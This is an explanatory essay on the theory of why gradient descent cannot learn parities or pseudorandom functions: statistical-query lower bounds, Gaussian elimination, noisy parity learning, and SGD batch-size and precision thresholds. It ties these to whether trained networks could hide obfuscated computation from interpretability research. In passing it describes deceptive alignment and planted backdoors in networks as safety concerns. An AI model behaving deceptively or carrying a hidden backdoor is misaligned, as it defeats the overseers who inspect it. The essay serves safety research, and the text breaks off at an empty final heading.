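# Why gradient descent fails to learn parities and pseudorandom functions, and whether that keeps trained networks free of obfuscated computation

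## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on the numbers inside it, often billions of them. Engineers choose the network's general structure, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the trained network can read every number, but the numbers come with no explanation, so a researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its answers has to work backwards from them.

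Cryptography gives a reason to fear that working backwards could fail completely. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including the one inside a neural network, can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell from its code how it works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, accepts that standard analysis of a network scrambled in this way would be "hopeless in the worst case". In the worst case, somebody scrambles the network, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. But what reason is there to think that ordinary training never produces such networks by itself?

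The answer matters to ARC because the organization wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. The estimate would use the weights, a description of the inputs the model will receive, and structure that ARC hopes to detect as it enters the weights during training. ARC thinks it needs to watch training partly because finished weights could in principle be obfuscated. It worries, for example, about deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training so as to get the chance to behave differently later. If the computation behind such behaviour were unreadable, an inspector could miss it even after years of study.

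People give two reasons for optimism that trained networks are free of obfuscated computation. One is that training tends to find simple solutions, and the other is that it cannot find cryptographic ones. Both depend on how training handles parities and pseudorandom functions, which have very short programs but which gradient descent, the standard training method, fails to learn.

### Training as a search

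A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing the weights and constants, together called w, changes the function the network computes but not how its neurons are connected.

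Training needs a score. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over examples, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way,

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where L is the loss and η the step size, and then does it again, many thousands of times. The ideal version would use the population gradient, which averages over the whole distribution of data. In practice engineers use minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that average at each step from a small random batch of examples.

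Networks normally start training with random weights, because neurons in a layer that began identical would receive identical updates and never come to differ. Random initialisation also matters for the theorems about failure. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), these theorems need either enough randomness in the training procedure or a limit on how much information it retains from each example, and exact SGD from a carefully chosen non-random start can learn parities.

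Gradient descent is a form of local search. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* illustrates local search with noughts and crosses. The search starts with a random strategy, changes a few of its moves, keeps the change if the new strategy beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent is more efficient because it calculates a good small change instead of trying many. Both methods need a partly right answer to score better than a wrong one.

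### Functions with nothing to climb

Parities are the clearest case in which gradient descent fails to learn. A parity is a function that indicates whether an odd or even number of bits in a secret subset of the input are 1. For example, with three input bits, the secret subset could be the first and third. The table compares this parity with a guess that uses only the first bit.

| Input | Secret parity (bits 1 and 3) | Guess (bit 1 only) | Agree? |
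|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | no |

The guess contains half the secret and agrees with it on four inputs out of eight, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. The same is true of any two different parities on any number of bits: over all inputs, they agree exactly half the time. So a guess that has 49 of 50 secret bits right scores no better than a guess that has none of them. *The subset parity learning problem*, a tutorial post, likens the situation to a game of hot and cold played with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. (The theorem behind this treats a gradient as a set of statistical queries, which are requests for approximate averages over the labelled data.)

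The examples still contain enough information to identify the secret set. When the labels are noise-free, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the set, and Gaussian elimination can recover the set from little more than n examples on n bits. In the table, the rows 100, 010 and 001 are enough to determine it.

A pseudorandom function, or PRF, is harder to learn than a parity because no efficient learner succeeds, whether it uses gradients, elimination or any other method. A PRF is a family of functions with one public algorithm and a short secret key, say 128 random bits. Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the function from a truly random one (the formal definition makes "efficient" and "tell" exact). An efficient learner that could predict the function on new inputs would itself be such a test.

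Obfuscation is a property of a program rather than of the function it computes. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 compute the same function by different steps, and someone reading ordinary code can see which steps it uses. If the program is obfuscated, an efficient reader cannot see this. Informally, studying the code reveals no more than running it on inputs would, though the formal definitions that cryptographers can meet guarantee somewhat less.

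### Two arguments, and a first objection

The usual measure of simplicity in this debate is description length, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The counterpart for strings is Kolmogorov complexity. ARC explains it with a string of zeros, which has very low complexity, and a random string, whose complexity is about equal to its length. Description length does not count the program's running time. ARC's example is AlphaZero, the game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of a few board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to regenerate the whole network, so its description is short even though carrying it out takes an enormous computation.

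The simplicity argument is that, among the networks that fit the data, training tends to produce ones with short descriptions. Obfuscation makes a plain program longer and more convoluted, so training should produce the plain program instead. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues support the premise about training. They treat a network's architecture as fixing a prior, meaning the starting odds over the functions it could compute, and argue that these odds favour simple functions before any training on data.

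The search argument is that gradient descent works by small steps that lower the loss, and cryptographic structure offers no such steps because a nearly correct key is as useless as a wrong one. Training will therefore not find the structure, even if a programmer could write it as a short program. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* expresses a related intuition, calling it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce a construction as precise as an obfuscated PRF.

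Parities and PRFs are a problem for the simplicity argument because their descriptions are so short. A typical function from 100 bits to one bit has no description much shorter than its full table of answers, which has 2^100 entries (more than 10^30). A parity on 100 bits needs only a line of code and 100 bits to mark which positions are in the secret set. If only 10 of the 100 positions matter, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets, and 44 bits are enough to pick one out. A PRF needs a program that is the same for every key, plus the 128 bits of the key. A preference for short programs therefore ranks these functions far ahead of nearly all others. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a commentary on the research behind the simplicity argument, uses a parity as its example of a simple function, namely whether the number of black pixels in an image is even.

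Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, quantify the objection by comparing how many examples and how much computation two learners need. The first learner tries every program in order of length and keeps the first one that fits. If the true rule is a program of L symbols, the number of examples this learner needs grows only in proportion to L, but the number of programs it must try grows exponentially. With 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 10^20 candidates. The second learner, gradient descent, avoids this search but needs more examples. For a parity over k of n bits, they prove that a version of SGD with limited precision needs a number of fresh examples that grows at least as the square root of the number of possible secret sets, divided by a factor for the precision of each gradient value. A learner that literally prefers short programs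 therefore fails on parities because it has too many programs to try, while gradient descent, the procedure engineers run, fails because it needs too many examples.

Singhal and colleagues also tried a third way of searching, in which they had a pretrained language model propose candidate programs and scored each one on held-out examples. On tasks that included several variants of parity, this often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. They also used SGD to train transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on the same tasks. These transformers commonly fitted their training examples but failed on new inputs. The language model was also trained by gradient descent, but on other data that presumably contained plenty of code for parities, so its success is not evidence that gradient descent can find a parity from its labels.

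A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that training favors simplicity under a different measure, one by which parities and PRFs are not simple. That may well be right, but the defender then has to explain what that measure is and why obfuscated programs score badly on it.

### Representing, finding and understanding

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that some network computes a given function, that training will find such a network, and that an inspector who has the network can work out what it does. Parities show that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

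A parity is easy to represent with a neural network. For the secret set in the table, let s be the sum of the first and third bits. Two neurons compute the parity as ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which equals 0 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 2. Adding 2·ReLU(s − 2), subtracting 2·ReLU(s − 3), and so on extends this to k secret bits with k neurons. The network is also easy to understand, because the inputs with non-zero weights are the secret set, so the only difficulty is finding the network.

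Neural networks can also implement much more elaborate cryptography. ARC notes that Boolean circuits, the wiring diagrams of ordinary digital logic, are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so a network of reasonable size can compute a PRF. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a network that contains the public key of a digital signature scheme, and in one concrete version four layers are enough. Somebody designed that network, so it shows that networks can represent this kind of computation, but not whether training would find it without help.

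In the discussion under his 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman distinguishes SGD from an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs up every possible setting of the weights at once. The Bayesian learner would find a PRF quite quickly, because some settings encode one. SGD runs for a realistic length of time and visits only the settings along its path, so Furman expects it almost never to find one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a theorem that even shallow networks can encode prediction problems as hard as breaking certain encryption, even for a learner that can output any efficient predictor. The hard examples in that theorem come from encrypted random messages, so it does not show that learning from photographs or prose is hard.

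Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* illustrates the difference between seeing a network and understanding it. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights and challenged people to work out what it did. It returned 0 for almost any input. A student named Alex saw at once that nobody had trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers. Alex merged redundant neurons until about two million nodes had shrunk to 75,000, then gave the remainder to automatic solvers, which got stuck. Alex then reasoned that the designers would have wanted a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a standard tool for scrambling data into a short fingerprint. Alex compared the network's internal values with those of common hashes and found that it computed one called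 MD5. Even then, Alex could find an input with a non-zero output only because the designers had built the answer from two English words, which left few enough combinations to try by brute force.

Jane Street meant its network to be solvable, and people trying to reverse it could guess at the designer's intentions. An ordinary trained network has no such intentions to guess at, but nobody chose it for being hard to reverse. It could therefore be harder or easier to reverse than Jane Street's network.

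Unreadability and unlearnability are also properties of different things. Furman distinguishes a network's weights, the effective program they carry out, and the function that program computes. Theorems about parities and PRFs show that training cannot reach certain functions. Obfuscation is a property of the program, and an unreadable program can compute a function that is easy to learn. ARC has this difference in mind when it adds that a trained network could much more plausibly be obfuscated in an informal sense, given how little of most networks researchers can yet read. Their current difficulty is weak evidence that the networks will stay unreadable. Still, a network's internal workings might resist every efficient analysis without meeting any cryptographic definition of obfuscation. An inspector would need either argument to rule out this broader possibility, called obfuscation-like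 computation.

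## Statistical queries and why parities defeat them

A learner that tests guesses about a parity one at a time gets no help from a guess that is nearly right, but it could also measure other statistics of the data. For example, it could measure how often the label is 1 when the first three bits are equal, or when most of the bits are 1. The theorem that rules out all such strategies came from work on a different problem, learning when some of the labels are wrong.

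### Learning from averages alone

By the early 1990s computer scientists had a good theory of learning from correct examples, but only a few algorithms that still worked when some examples were incorrect. The usual model of incorrect data is classification noise, in which each label is flipped independently with some probability η below one half. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, first presented in 1993, Kearns looked for a general condition under which an algorithm would still work despite this noise, and settled on requiring that the algorithm never look at an individual example.

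The learner instead queries an oracle, an idealised source of answers about a hidden function f and a distribution of inputs. Each statistical query consists of a function q, which takes an input x and its label f(x) and returns 0 or 1, and a tolerance τ between 0 and 1. The oracle replies with a number within τ of the probability that q(x, f(x)) = 1 for a random input x. Any number in that range is a correct reply, so the learner can't assume that the errors are random or will average out if it repeats the query. For example, the learner can ask how often the first two bits are equal and the label is 1, with tolerance 0.01. If the true frequency is 0.25, the oracle may return anything from 0.24 to 0.26.

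A learner with ordinary examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a sample. An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of τ requires on the order of 1/τ² examples. Kearns therefore counts a learner as efficient only if the number of queries, the time to compute each q and 1/τ all grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

A learner can correct averages for label noise. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and the learner wants to know how often the label equals the first input bit. If the true frequency is p, the observed frequency is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so an observed 58% means a true 60%. For a general query, Kearns splits the inputs by whether flipping the label would change q, and corrects only for those where it would. The correction magnifies sampling errors, so the learner needs more examples (about 1.6 times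 as many at 10% noise). Any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is therefore also learnable from noisy examples.

Kearns examined the algorithms of the time and found that nearly all either used averages already or could with modest changes. The notable exception was the method for learning parities.

### Why each answer rules out so few parities

Later authors, including Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, usually let q return −1 or +1 and have the oracle estimate its average. This changes the scale of τ by a factor of two and makes the algebra tidier. Labels also become +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, so that XOR turns into multiplication. The parity with secret set S is then

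χ_S(x) = (−1)^(number of 1s among the bits of x in S).

The correlation of two functions is the average of their product. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time. All inputs are equally likely throughout.

Any two different parities have correlation exactly 0. The product of χ_S and χ_T is a parity over the bits in only one of the two sets, because a bit in both sets counts twice and cancels. We can choose one of the remaining bits and pair each input with the input that differs only in that bit. The product is +1 on one member of each pair and −1 on the other, so its average is 0.

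Now take any query q(x, y), where y is the label. For each input x, let a(x) be the average of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and let g(x) be half their difference. Then q(x, y) = a(x) + y·g(x), and the number that the oracle has to approximate is

average of a(x) + average of f(x)·g(x).

The average of a(x) does not depend on f, so a learner that knows the input distribution could compute it without labels. The query gives information about f only through the correlation between f and the single function g.

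How many parities can g correlate with? The 2^n parities behave like perpendicular axes. Every function on n-bit inputs is a weighted sum of them, and the weight on χ_S is the correlation of the function with χ_S. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem for these axes, gives

sum over all S of (correlation of g with χ_S)² = average of g(x)² ≤ 1.

If g has a correlation larger than t in absolute value with N parities, the left side is more than N·t², so N is at most 1/t². A function can get close to this limit by correlating weakly with many parities. For example, a majority vote among 5,000 randomly chosen parities agrees with each one on about 50.6% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.011.

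Suppose the oracle answers every query with the average of a(x), as though the correlation were zero. This answer is correct for every parity whose correlation with g is no larger than τ, so each answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. Adapting later queries to earlier answers doesn't help, since the answers are the same whatever the secret is. After m queries, the learner has eliminated at most m/τ² parities. If two candidates remain, they disagree on half of all inputs, so no hypothesis can match both on more than three quarters of inputs. For most of the remaining candidates, the learner can barely do better than chance, because the same bound applies to its final hypothesis, which can be right on more than 50.5% of inputs for at most 10,000 parities.

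On 100 bits there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, parities. With tolerance 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs about 10^26 queries. At a billion queries a second, that would take four billion years. If the learner knows that the secret contains exactly 10 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 candidates and it needs about 10^9 queries; a computer can make that many. If the secret contains three bits, there are 161,700 candidates and the bound is only about 16 queries.

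More precise answers reduce the number of queries needed but require more examples per query. With tolerance 0.0001, a query could rule out 10^8 parities, and the bound for 10-bit secrets drops to about 170,000 queries. But each answer then takes around 10^8 examples instead of 10^4. If the learner draws fresh examples for every query, it needs about 1.7 × 10^13 examples in total at either tolerance, which is the number of candidate parities.

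The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time between queries, and it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. Kearns's original proof also had these properties, but it used a different argument. Kearns chose the secret set at random and showed that, for any fixed query, the variance of the true answer is at most 1/2^(n+2). For 100 bits, the answer typically differs by less than 10^−15 between secrets.

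### The SQ dimension

The argument works for parities because there are so many of them and every two are uncorrelated. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) turned this into a measure for any class of functions, called the SQ dimension. For a given input distribution, it is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. The paper proves that when d is at least 16 and every query's tolerance is at least 1/d^(1/3), a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to beat guessing by more than 1/d³.

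They also proved a converse. A learner that has a longest possible list of d such functions can do slightly better than guessing with d queries of tolerance 1/(3d³), by asking for the target's correlation with each function on the list. At least one correlation must be noticeably different from zero, because otherwise adding the target would make a longer list.

Reyzin uses a looser definition, which requires only that the correlations be at most 1/d, and gives a lower bound of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Szörényi gives a short proof in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009). Let A be the number of functions on the list whose correlation with a given query function is at least τ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Aτ)² ≤ A + A²/d, so A ≤ d/(dτ² − 1). The same limit holds for negative correlations, so one uninformative answer eliminates at most twice that many of the d functions. For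 all parities on n bits, d is 2^n, and for parities over k of n bits, it is at least the number of possible secret sets. The general formula then gives about half the query count obtained from Parseval's identity.

A class of functions can be hard to learn from statistical queries just because it contains many parities. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, can compute any parity of 10 bits with 1,024 leaves. On inputs of 1,024 bits there are about 3 × 10^23 such parities. Blum and colleagues concluded that no efficient statistical-query learner can learn all small decision trees, and that this limit applies to ID3, a popular tree-building algorithm of the time. People still fit decision trees to data successfully, presumably because the patterns they look for are seldom hidden parities. A large SQ dimension means that a class contains many hard functions,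 but we can infer little from it about how often they occur.

A correlational query is a weaker kind of query, in which the learner submits a function h of the input alone and the oracle returns the average of h(x)·f(x) to within τ. Reyzin credits this variant to Bshouty and Feldman, who used the split into a(x) and g(x) to show that a learner that knows the input distribution can learn just as much with correlational queries. The restriction can matter a great deal when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Feldman showed in 2011 that half-spaces, functions that separate inputs by a flat boundary, are learnable under every distribution from statistical queries but not from correlational queries alone.

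### What Gaussian elimination does differently

Gaussian elimination finds a parity easily when the labels are correct. Take a secret subset of four bits, and let s₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to it and 0 otherwise, and so on up to s₄. With labels written as 0 and 1 again, four examples give these equations modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
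| 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0101 | 1 | s₂ + s₄ = 1 |

Adding the top two equations gives s₁ + s₃ = 1, because s₂ appears twice and cancels. Adding s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 to this leaves s₄ = 1. The bottom equation then gives s₂ = 0, and substituting that into the top two gives s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 0. The secret set consists of the first and fourth bits.

For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the secret with probability above 99.9%, and a computer can calculate it from them in a fraction of a second. A statistical-query learner needs about 10^26 queries to find the same secret.

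Elimination succeeds because it combines examples. For every parity, if one input is the sum of several others modulo 2, its label is exactly the sum of their labels modulo 2. A statistical query returns the average of a function computed on each example separately, which discards these relations. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, showed that queries about groups of n examples would be enough to learn parities. The learner could ask for the probability that n random examples have a unique solution and that this solution puts the first bit in the secret set. The answer is about 0.29 if the bit belongs and 0 if it doesn't, so a tolerance of 0.1 is enough to tell which, and n such queries find the whole secret. The paper also proves that if an efficient learner can beat guessing with queries about groups whose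 size grows only like log n, another can do so with single-example queries.

### Parities with noisy labels

Elimination is sensitive to label noise. In the four-bit system, every bit of the solution depends on the label of 1011, so if noise flips that label, all four bits come out wrong and elimination returns the second and third bits as the secret set.

With noise rate η, a sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. On 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to find each bit of the secret, and at 10% noise such a sum is correct 50.0007% of the time. The learner could instead keep drawing batches of 100 examples, solving each one and checking the solution against further data, until it finds a batch with no errors. About one batch in 38,000 is clean, so this is practical at 100 bits, but it is hopeless at 1,000 bits, where the odds of a clean batch are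 worse than one in 10^45. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, lists elimination as the folklore method for noise rates below roughly 1/n, at which a batch of n examples has a decent chance of being clean.

Finding a parity at a constant noise rate is called learning parity with noise (LPN). A number of examples proportional to n is still enough to identify the secret parity, if the learner has time to check all 2^n parities and pick the one that fits best. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method, which adds examples together as Gaussian elimination does but uses far fewer in each sum.

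With 100 bits, their algorithm could start by drawing about five million examples and dividing each input into five blocks of 20 bits. It then groups the examples by their last block, which can take about a million values. In each group it picks one example, adds it to all the others modulo 2, labels included, and discards it. Every remaining example now has zeros in its last block. The algorithm repeats this for the fourth, third and second blocks, which leaves about a million examples. Each is a sum of 16 originals, and only its first 20 bits can be non-zero. There is a good chance that one of them is 1 followed by 99 zeros, and its label is then the first bit of the secret, unless noise has flipped it. At 10% noise the label is right 51.4% of the time, which is enough to find the bit by majority vote over tens of thousands of repetitions with new examples.

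With the best choice of block size, the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), compared with 2^n for trying every parity. The saving is modest, but it is enough to show that an algorithm can tolerate noise without confining itself to averages, which settled a question about Kearns's model. When the secret lies within the first log n · log log n bits, the algorithm learns the parity in polynomial time despite noise, while no statistical-query algorithm can do so efficiently.

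Progress since then has been slight. Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ above zero, but increased the running time to 2^O(n/log log n). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that these two algorithms are still the best known after more than 20 years. Cryptographers have built encryption and message authentication on the assumption that no much better algorithm exists. For sparse parities with noise, where the secret parity involves only k bits, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives the best known running time as n^(ck) for a constant c below 1. The corresponding conjecture is that no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than linearly in k.

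Unlike the statistical-query bound, the hardness of LPN has not been proven. Researchers believe it because decades of attempts to disprove it have failed. Such beliefs can change. In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on lattice-based encryption, a different system that experts had also trusted. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack was a theoretical surprise but is useless in practice, since it would take a quantum computer with more parts than the observable universe has atoms.

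The theorem applies only to learners that use averages, and some lower bounds for other restricted kinds of algorithm also fail to cover methods like elimination. Bangachev points out that one standard way of predicting hardness, based on what low-degree polynomials can compute, classes some noisy systems of equations as hard at every noise level. Algorithms with an elimination step nevertheless solve these systems when the noise is low. Kothari and colleagues prove a similar gap for sum-of-squares, a powerful general family of optimisation methods.

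### What the lower bound leaves open

For every statistical-query learner that makes too few queries, there is some parity it fails to find. But no single parity is hard for every learner. For example, a program that ignores the data and always outputs the parity of the first and fourth bits learns that function perfectly. Kearns's calculation with a random secret gives the stronger result that an efficient learner fails on nearly all parities. A particular parity, such as the parity of all 100 bits, could still be among the exceptions, so showing that gradient descent fails on it takes a separate argument.

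The proof also allows the oracle's errors to be as unhelpful as possible. The oracle returns the same number whatever the secret is, whereas a real average over examples has random errors and still depends slightly on the secret. Lower bounds also hold for oracles with random errors. Reyzin describes an "honest" oracle, which draws new examples for each query and returns the average of q over them. A learner with this oracle needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension, a result Yang proved in 2005 and Feldman, Reyzin and others later strengthened. For 10-bit secrets among 100 bits, that is on the order of 10^13 examples. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) extends statistical-query lower bounds to an oracle that draws random examples and returns one bit at a time.

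Both of these oracles still limit what the learner gets from each example. The honest oracle uses new examples for each query and reduces each example to +1 or −1 before averaging, so the learner never sees a complete input with its label. A learner that could repeatedly request very precise averages over the same small batch might reconstruct the batch and run elimination on it.

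## When gradient descent is bound by the statistical-query limit

Gradient descent uses its examples only through gradients, which are averages over those examples. Whether the statistical-query bound applies depends on how many examples go into each average and how precisely the computer records the result.

### A gradient is a set of queries

Take a network whose output on input x is N(x), and train it on a parity f with labels +1 and −1. The usual squared loss is the average of ½(N(x) − f(x))². For a weight w_j, let g_j(x) be the rate at which N(x) changes as w_j grows. The population gradient for that weight is

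∂L/∂w_j = average of N(x)·g_j(x) − average of f(x)·g_j(x).

The first average does not involve the labels. The second is the correlation between the secret parity and the function g_j, so it is a correlational query. Gradient descent on a network with a million weights makes a million such queries at every step, and the answers determine the queries at the next step.

By Parseval's identity, the squared correlation of g_j with the secret, averaged over N possible secrets, is at most the average of g_j(x)² divided by N. Adding up over all the weights gives

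average over secrets of (length of the label-dependent part)² ≤ G²/N,

where G² is the average squared length of the vector (g_1(x), g_2(x), …). Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved this in 2017 as a bound on how much the gradient varies from one target to another, and Shamir extended the analysis in 2018 to periodic functions of continuous inputs.

If the secret can be any parity on 100 bits, the label-dependent part is typically less than 10^−15 of G. If the secret is a parity of exactly 10 of those bits, it is at most about 2 parts in 10 million, close to the last digit that standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps. For three bits the limit is 0.25%, and a few hundred thousand examples are enough to measure a signal of that size.

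When N is large, training is almost the same whatever the secret is. The part of the gradient that doesn't depend on the secret moves the network's outputs towards zero, which is the best constant prediction for labels that look like coin tosses.

A tiny difference between gradients could still matter if later steps amplified it, so proofs of failure usually add a little random noise to every step. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a bound of this kind using two quantities. Cross-predictability, CP, is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For parities over k of n bits it is one divided by the number of possible secret sets. Junk flow, JF, measures how far the gradients could carry the network if the labels were pure noise, and is the total length of those gradient steps over the whole of training. With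 noise of standard deviation σ on each weight and a fresh batch of m examples at each step,

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (JF/σ)·(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and trains for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with each gradient entry capped at 1. Its junk flow is at most 10,000. If σ is 0.01 and the gradients are exact population averages, the bound limits accuracy on 100-bit parities to about 53%. With batches of a million examples, the 1/m term dominates and the bound rises far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The noise is also heavy, as large as the biggest step the cap allows. For parities, Abbe and Sandon give a sharper bound, with a square root in place of the fourth root, that works with much less noise.

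They also prove that, for large enough n, noisy gradient descent on population gradients fails to learn parities if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and its noise has variance of at least 2^(−n/10). The step limit would be about 10^30 for 1,000 bits, but only about 1,000 for 100 bits.

Unlike the label noise that makes parities hard for every known algorithm, the noise in the theorem shrinks exponentially with n. If the labels had so little noise, a learner could round it away and run Gaussian elimination as usual. The noise stops gradient descent only because averaging has already cancelled nearly all of the signal.

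### A network that runs Gaussian elimination

Abbe and Sandon prove the opposite for SGD that uses one example at a time. For any learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve from examples, including parities, they construct a polynomial-size network and choose its starting weights so that SGD reaches almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps.

The gradient from a single example isn't averaged with others, so information about that example doesn't cancel out. For an example x with label y, the gradient equals (N(x) − y)·g_j(x), and a designer can arrange the network so that this value encodes a chosen fact about x. For example, suppose a weight w starts at 0 and contributes w·h(x) to an output that is otherwise 0, where h(x) is a bit that another part of the network computes from x. With labels of 0 and 1 and a step size of 1, a step on an example labelled 1 changes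 w from 0 to h(x), so the weight stores that bit. If the label is 0, the output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and w doesn't change.

Abbe and Sandon use controlled updates like this to build a working computer. Some of the weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network is a logic circuit that SGD leaves intact. When an example arrives, the circuit computes from it and the memory what a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, would store next. It then produces gradients that rewrite the right memory weights. After the last example, the circuit uses the stored result to label new inputs. The network receives each label only through its own error. For parities, the algorithm can learn from just the examples labelled 1, while for other problems the construction adds random bits to the input.

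Gaussian elimination has to store up to n equations of n bits each, so the network needs up to about n² bits of memory. Abbe and Sandon show in *On the universality of deep learning* that about n² connections in roughly log n layers are enough for SGD to learn parities. A theorem by Raz implies that SGD can't learn parities efficiently with many fewer than n²/log n connections of ordinary precision, even though a much smaller network can represent any parity.

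The construction still works with errors in every weight at every step, as long as they are smaller than about 1/(n²T), where T is the number of steps. Noise of that size is more than enough to stop a learner that uses population gradients.

The starting weights contain no information about the secret set, so this is a counterexample to the claim that SGD cannot learn parities. However, a designer built the elimination algorithm into those weights, and SGD only carries out the memory updates. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect SGD to build such a machine from ordinary random weights, but it does mean that no proof that SGD fails to learn parities can cover every network and initialization.

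Abbe and Sandon also identify changes that stop the machine from working. If each weight has about log n bits and each step updates far fewer than n/log n weights, single-example SGD fails on parities. It also fails if noise perturbs the starting weights and every step while the learning rate becomes very small, unless the loss has extremely large derivatives. The machine needs individual steps big enough to change a stored bit, whereas ordinary training with a smaller learning rate mostly takes more steps to make the same progress.

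### Batch size and precision

In practice, engineers average gradients over batches of more than one example, but not over the whole population. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how the power of SGD depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ. In their model, SGD clips each example's gradient entries to between −1 and 1, averages them over the batch, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ. The rounding can be off by up to 3ρ/4, in whichever direction is worst for the learner.

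If b is less than 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², SGD on any network of size polynomial in n, run for a number of steps polynomial in n, is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner.

One example can change the average of a batch of b examples by about 1/b. When the rounding precision ρ is finer than this, a specially built network can detect a single example's contribution, and Abbe and colleagues give a procedure that extracts a complete example from a series of batches. When the random variation of the batch average, about 1/√b, is well below ρ, the rounding hides it, and the learner gets only population averages, accurate to within about ρ. Nobody has settled what SGD can do between these two thresholds.

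For inputs of 100 bits, the thresholds are roughly as follows.

| Bits of precision | SGD can imitate any learner if the batch is smaller than | The statistical-query limit applies if the batch is much larger than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 300,000 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 20 billion |
| 24 | 2 million | 10^15 |

The right-hand column gives only orders of magnitude, because the theorem describes how the threshold grows with n. A fixed ρ is also a crude model of real computers, which mostly use floating-point numbers, where rounding errors are smaller for smaller values. Still, a batch of 256 examples with 16-bit gradients is far from the region where the statistical-query limit binds every network.

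Reusing the same examples throughout training doesn't bring the limit back. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples, if the gradient precision ρ is below 1/(8m). A parity on 100 bits is almost always determined by 110 examples, so a suitably built model would need only 10 bits of precision to learn it from that many.

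Reusing a batch can help even without a special machine, though not with parities. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) study targets that apply a fixed curve to a hidden direction in Gaussian data. If SGD takes two steps on the same batch, the first step changes the weights in proportion to the labels, so the second gradient contains squares and higher powers of the labels. For some cubic curves in d dimensions, this reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to about d, but only if the first step is large enough. When the labels are +1 and −1, as they are for parities, every power of a label is either 1 or the label itself, so the extra terms give no new information.

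### A bound that fades with precision

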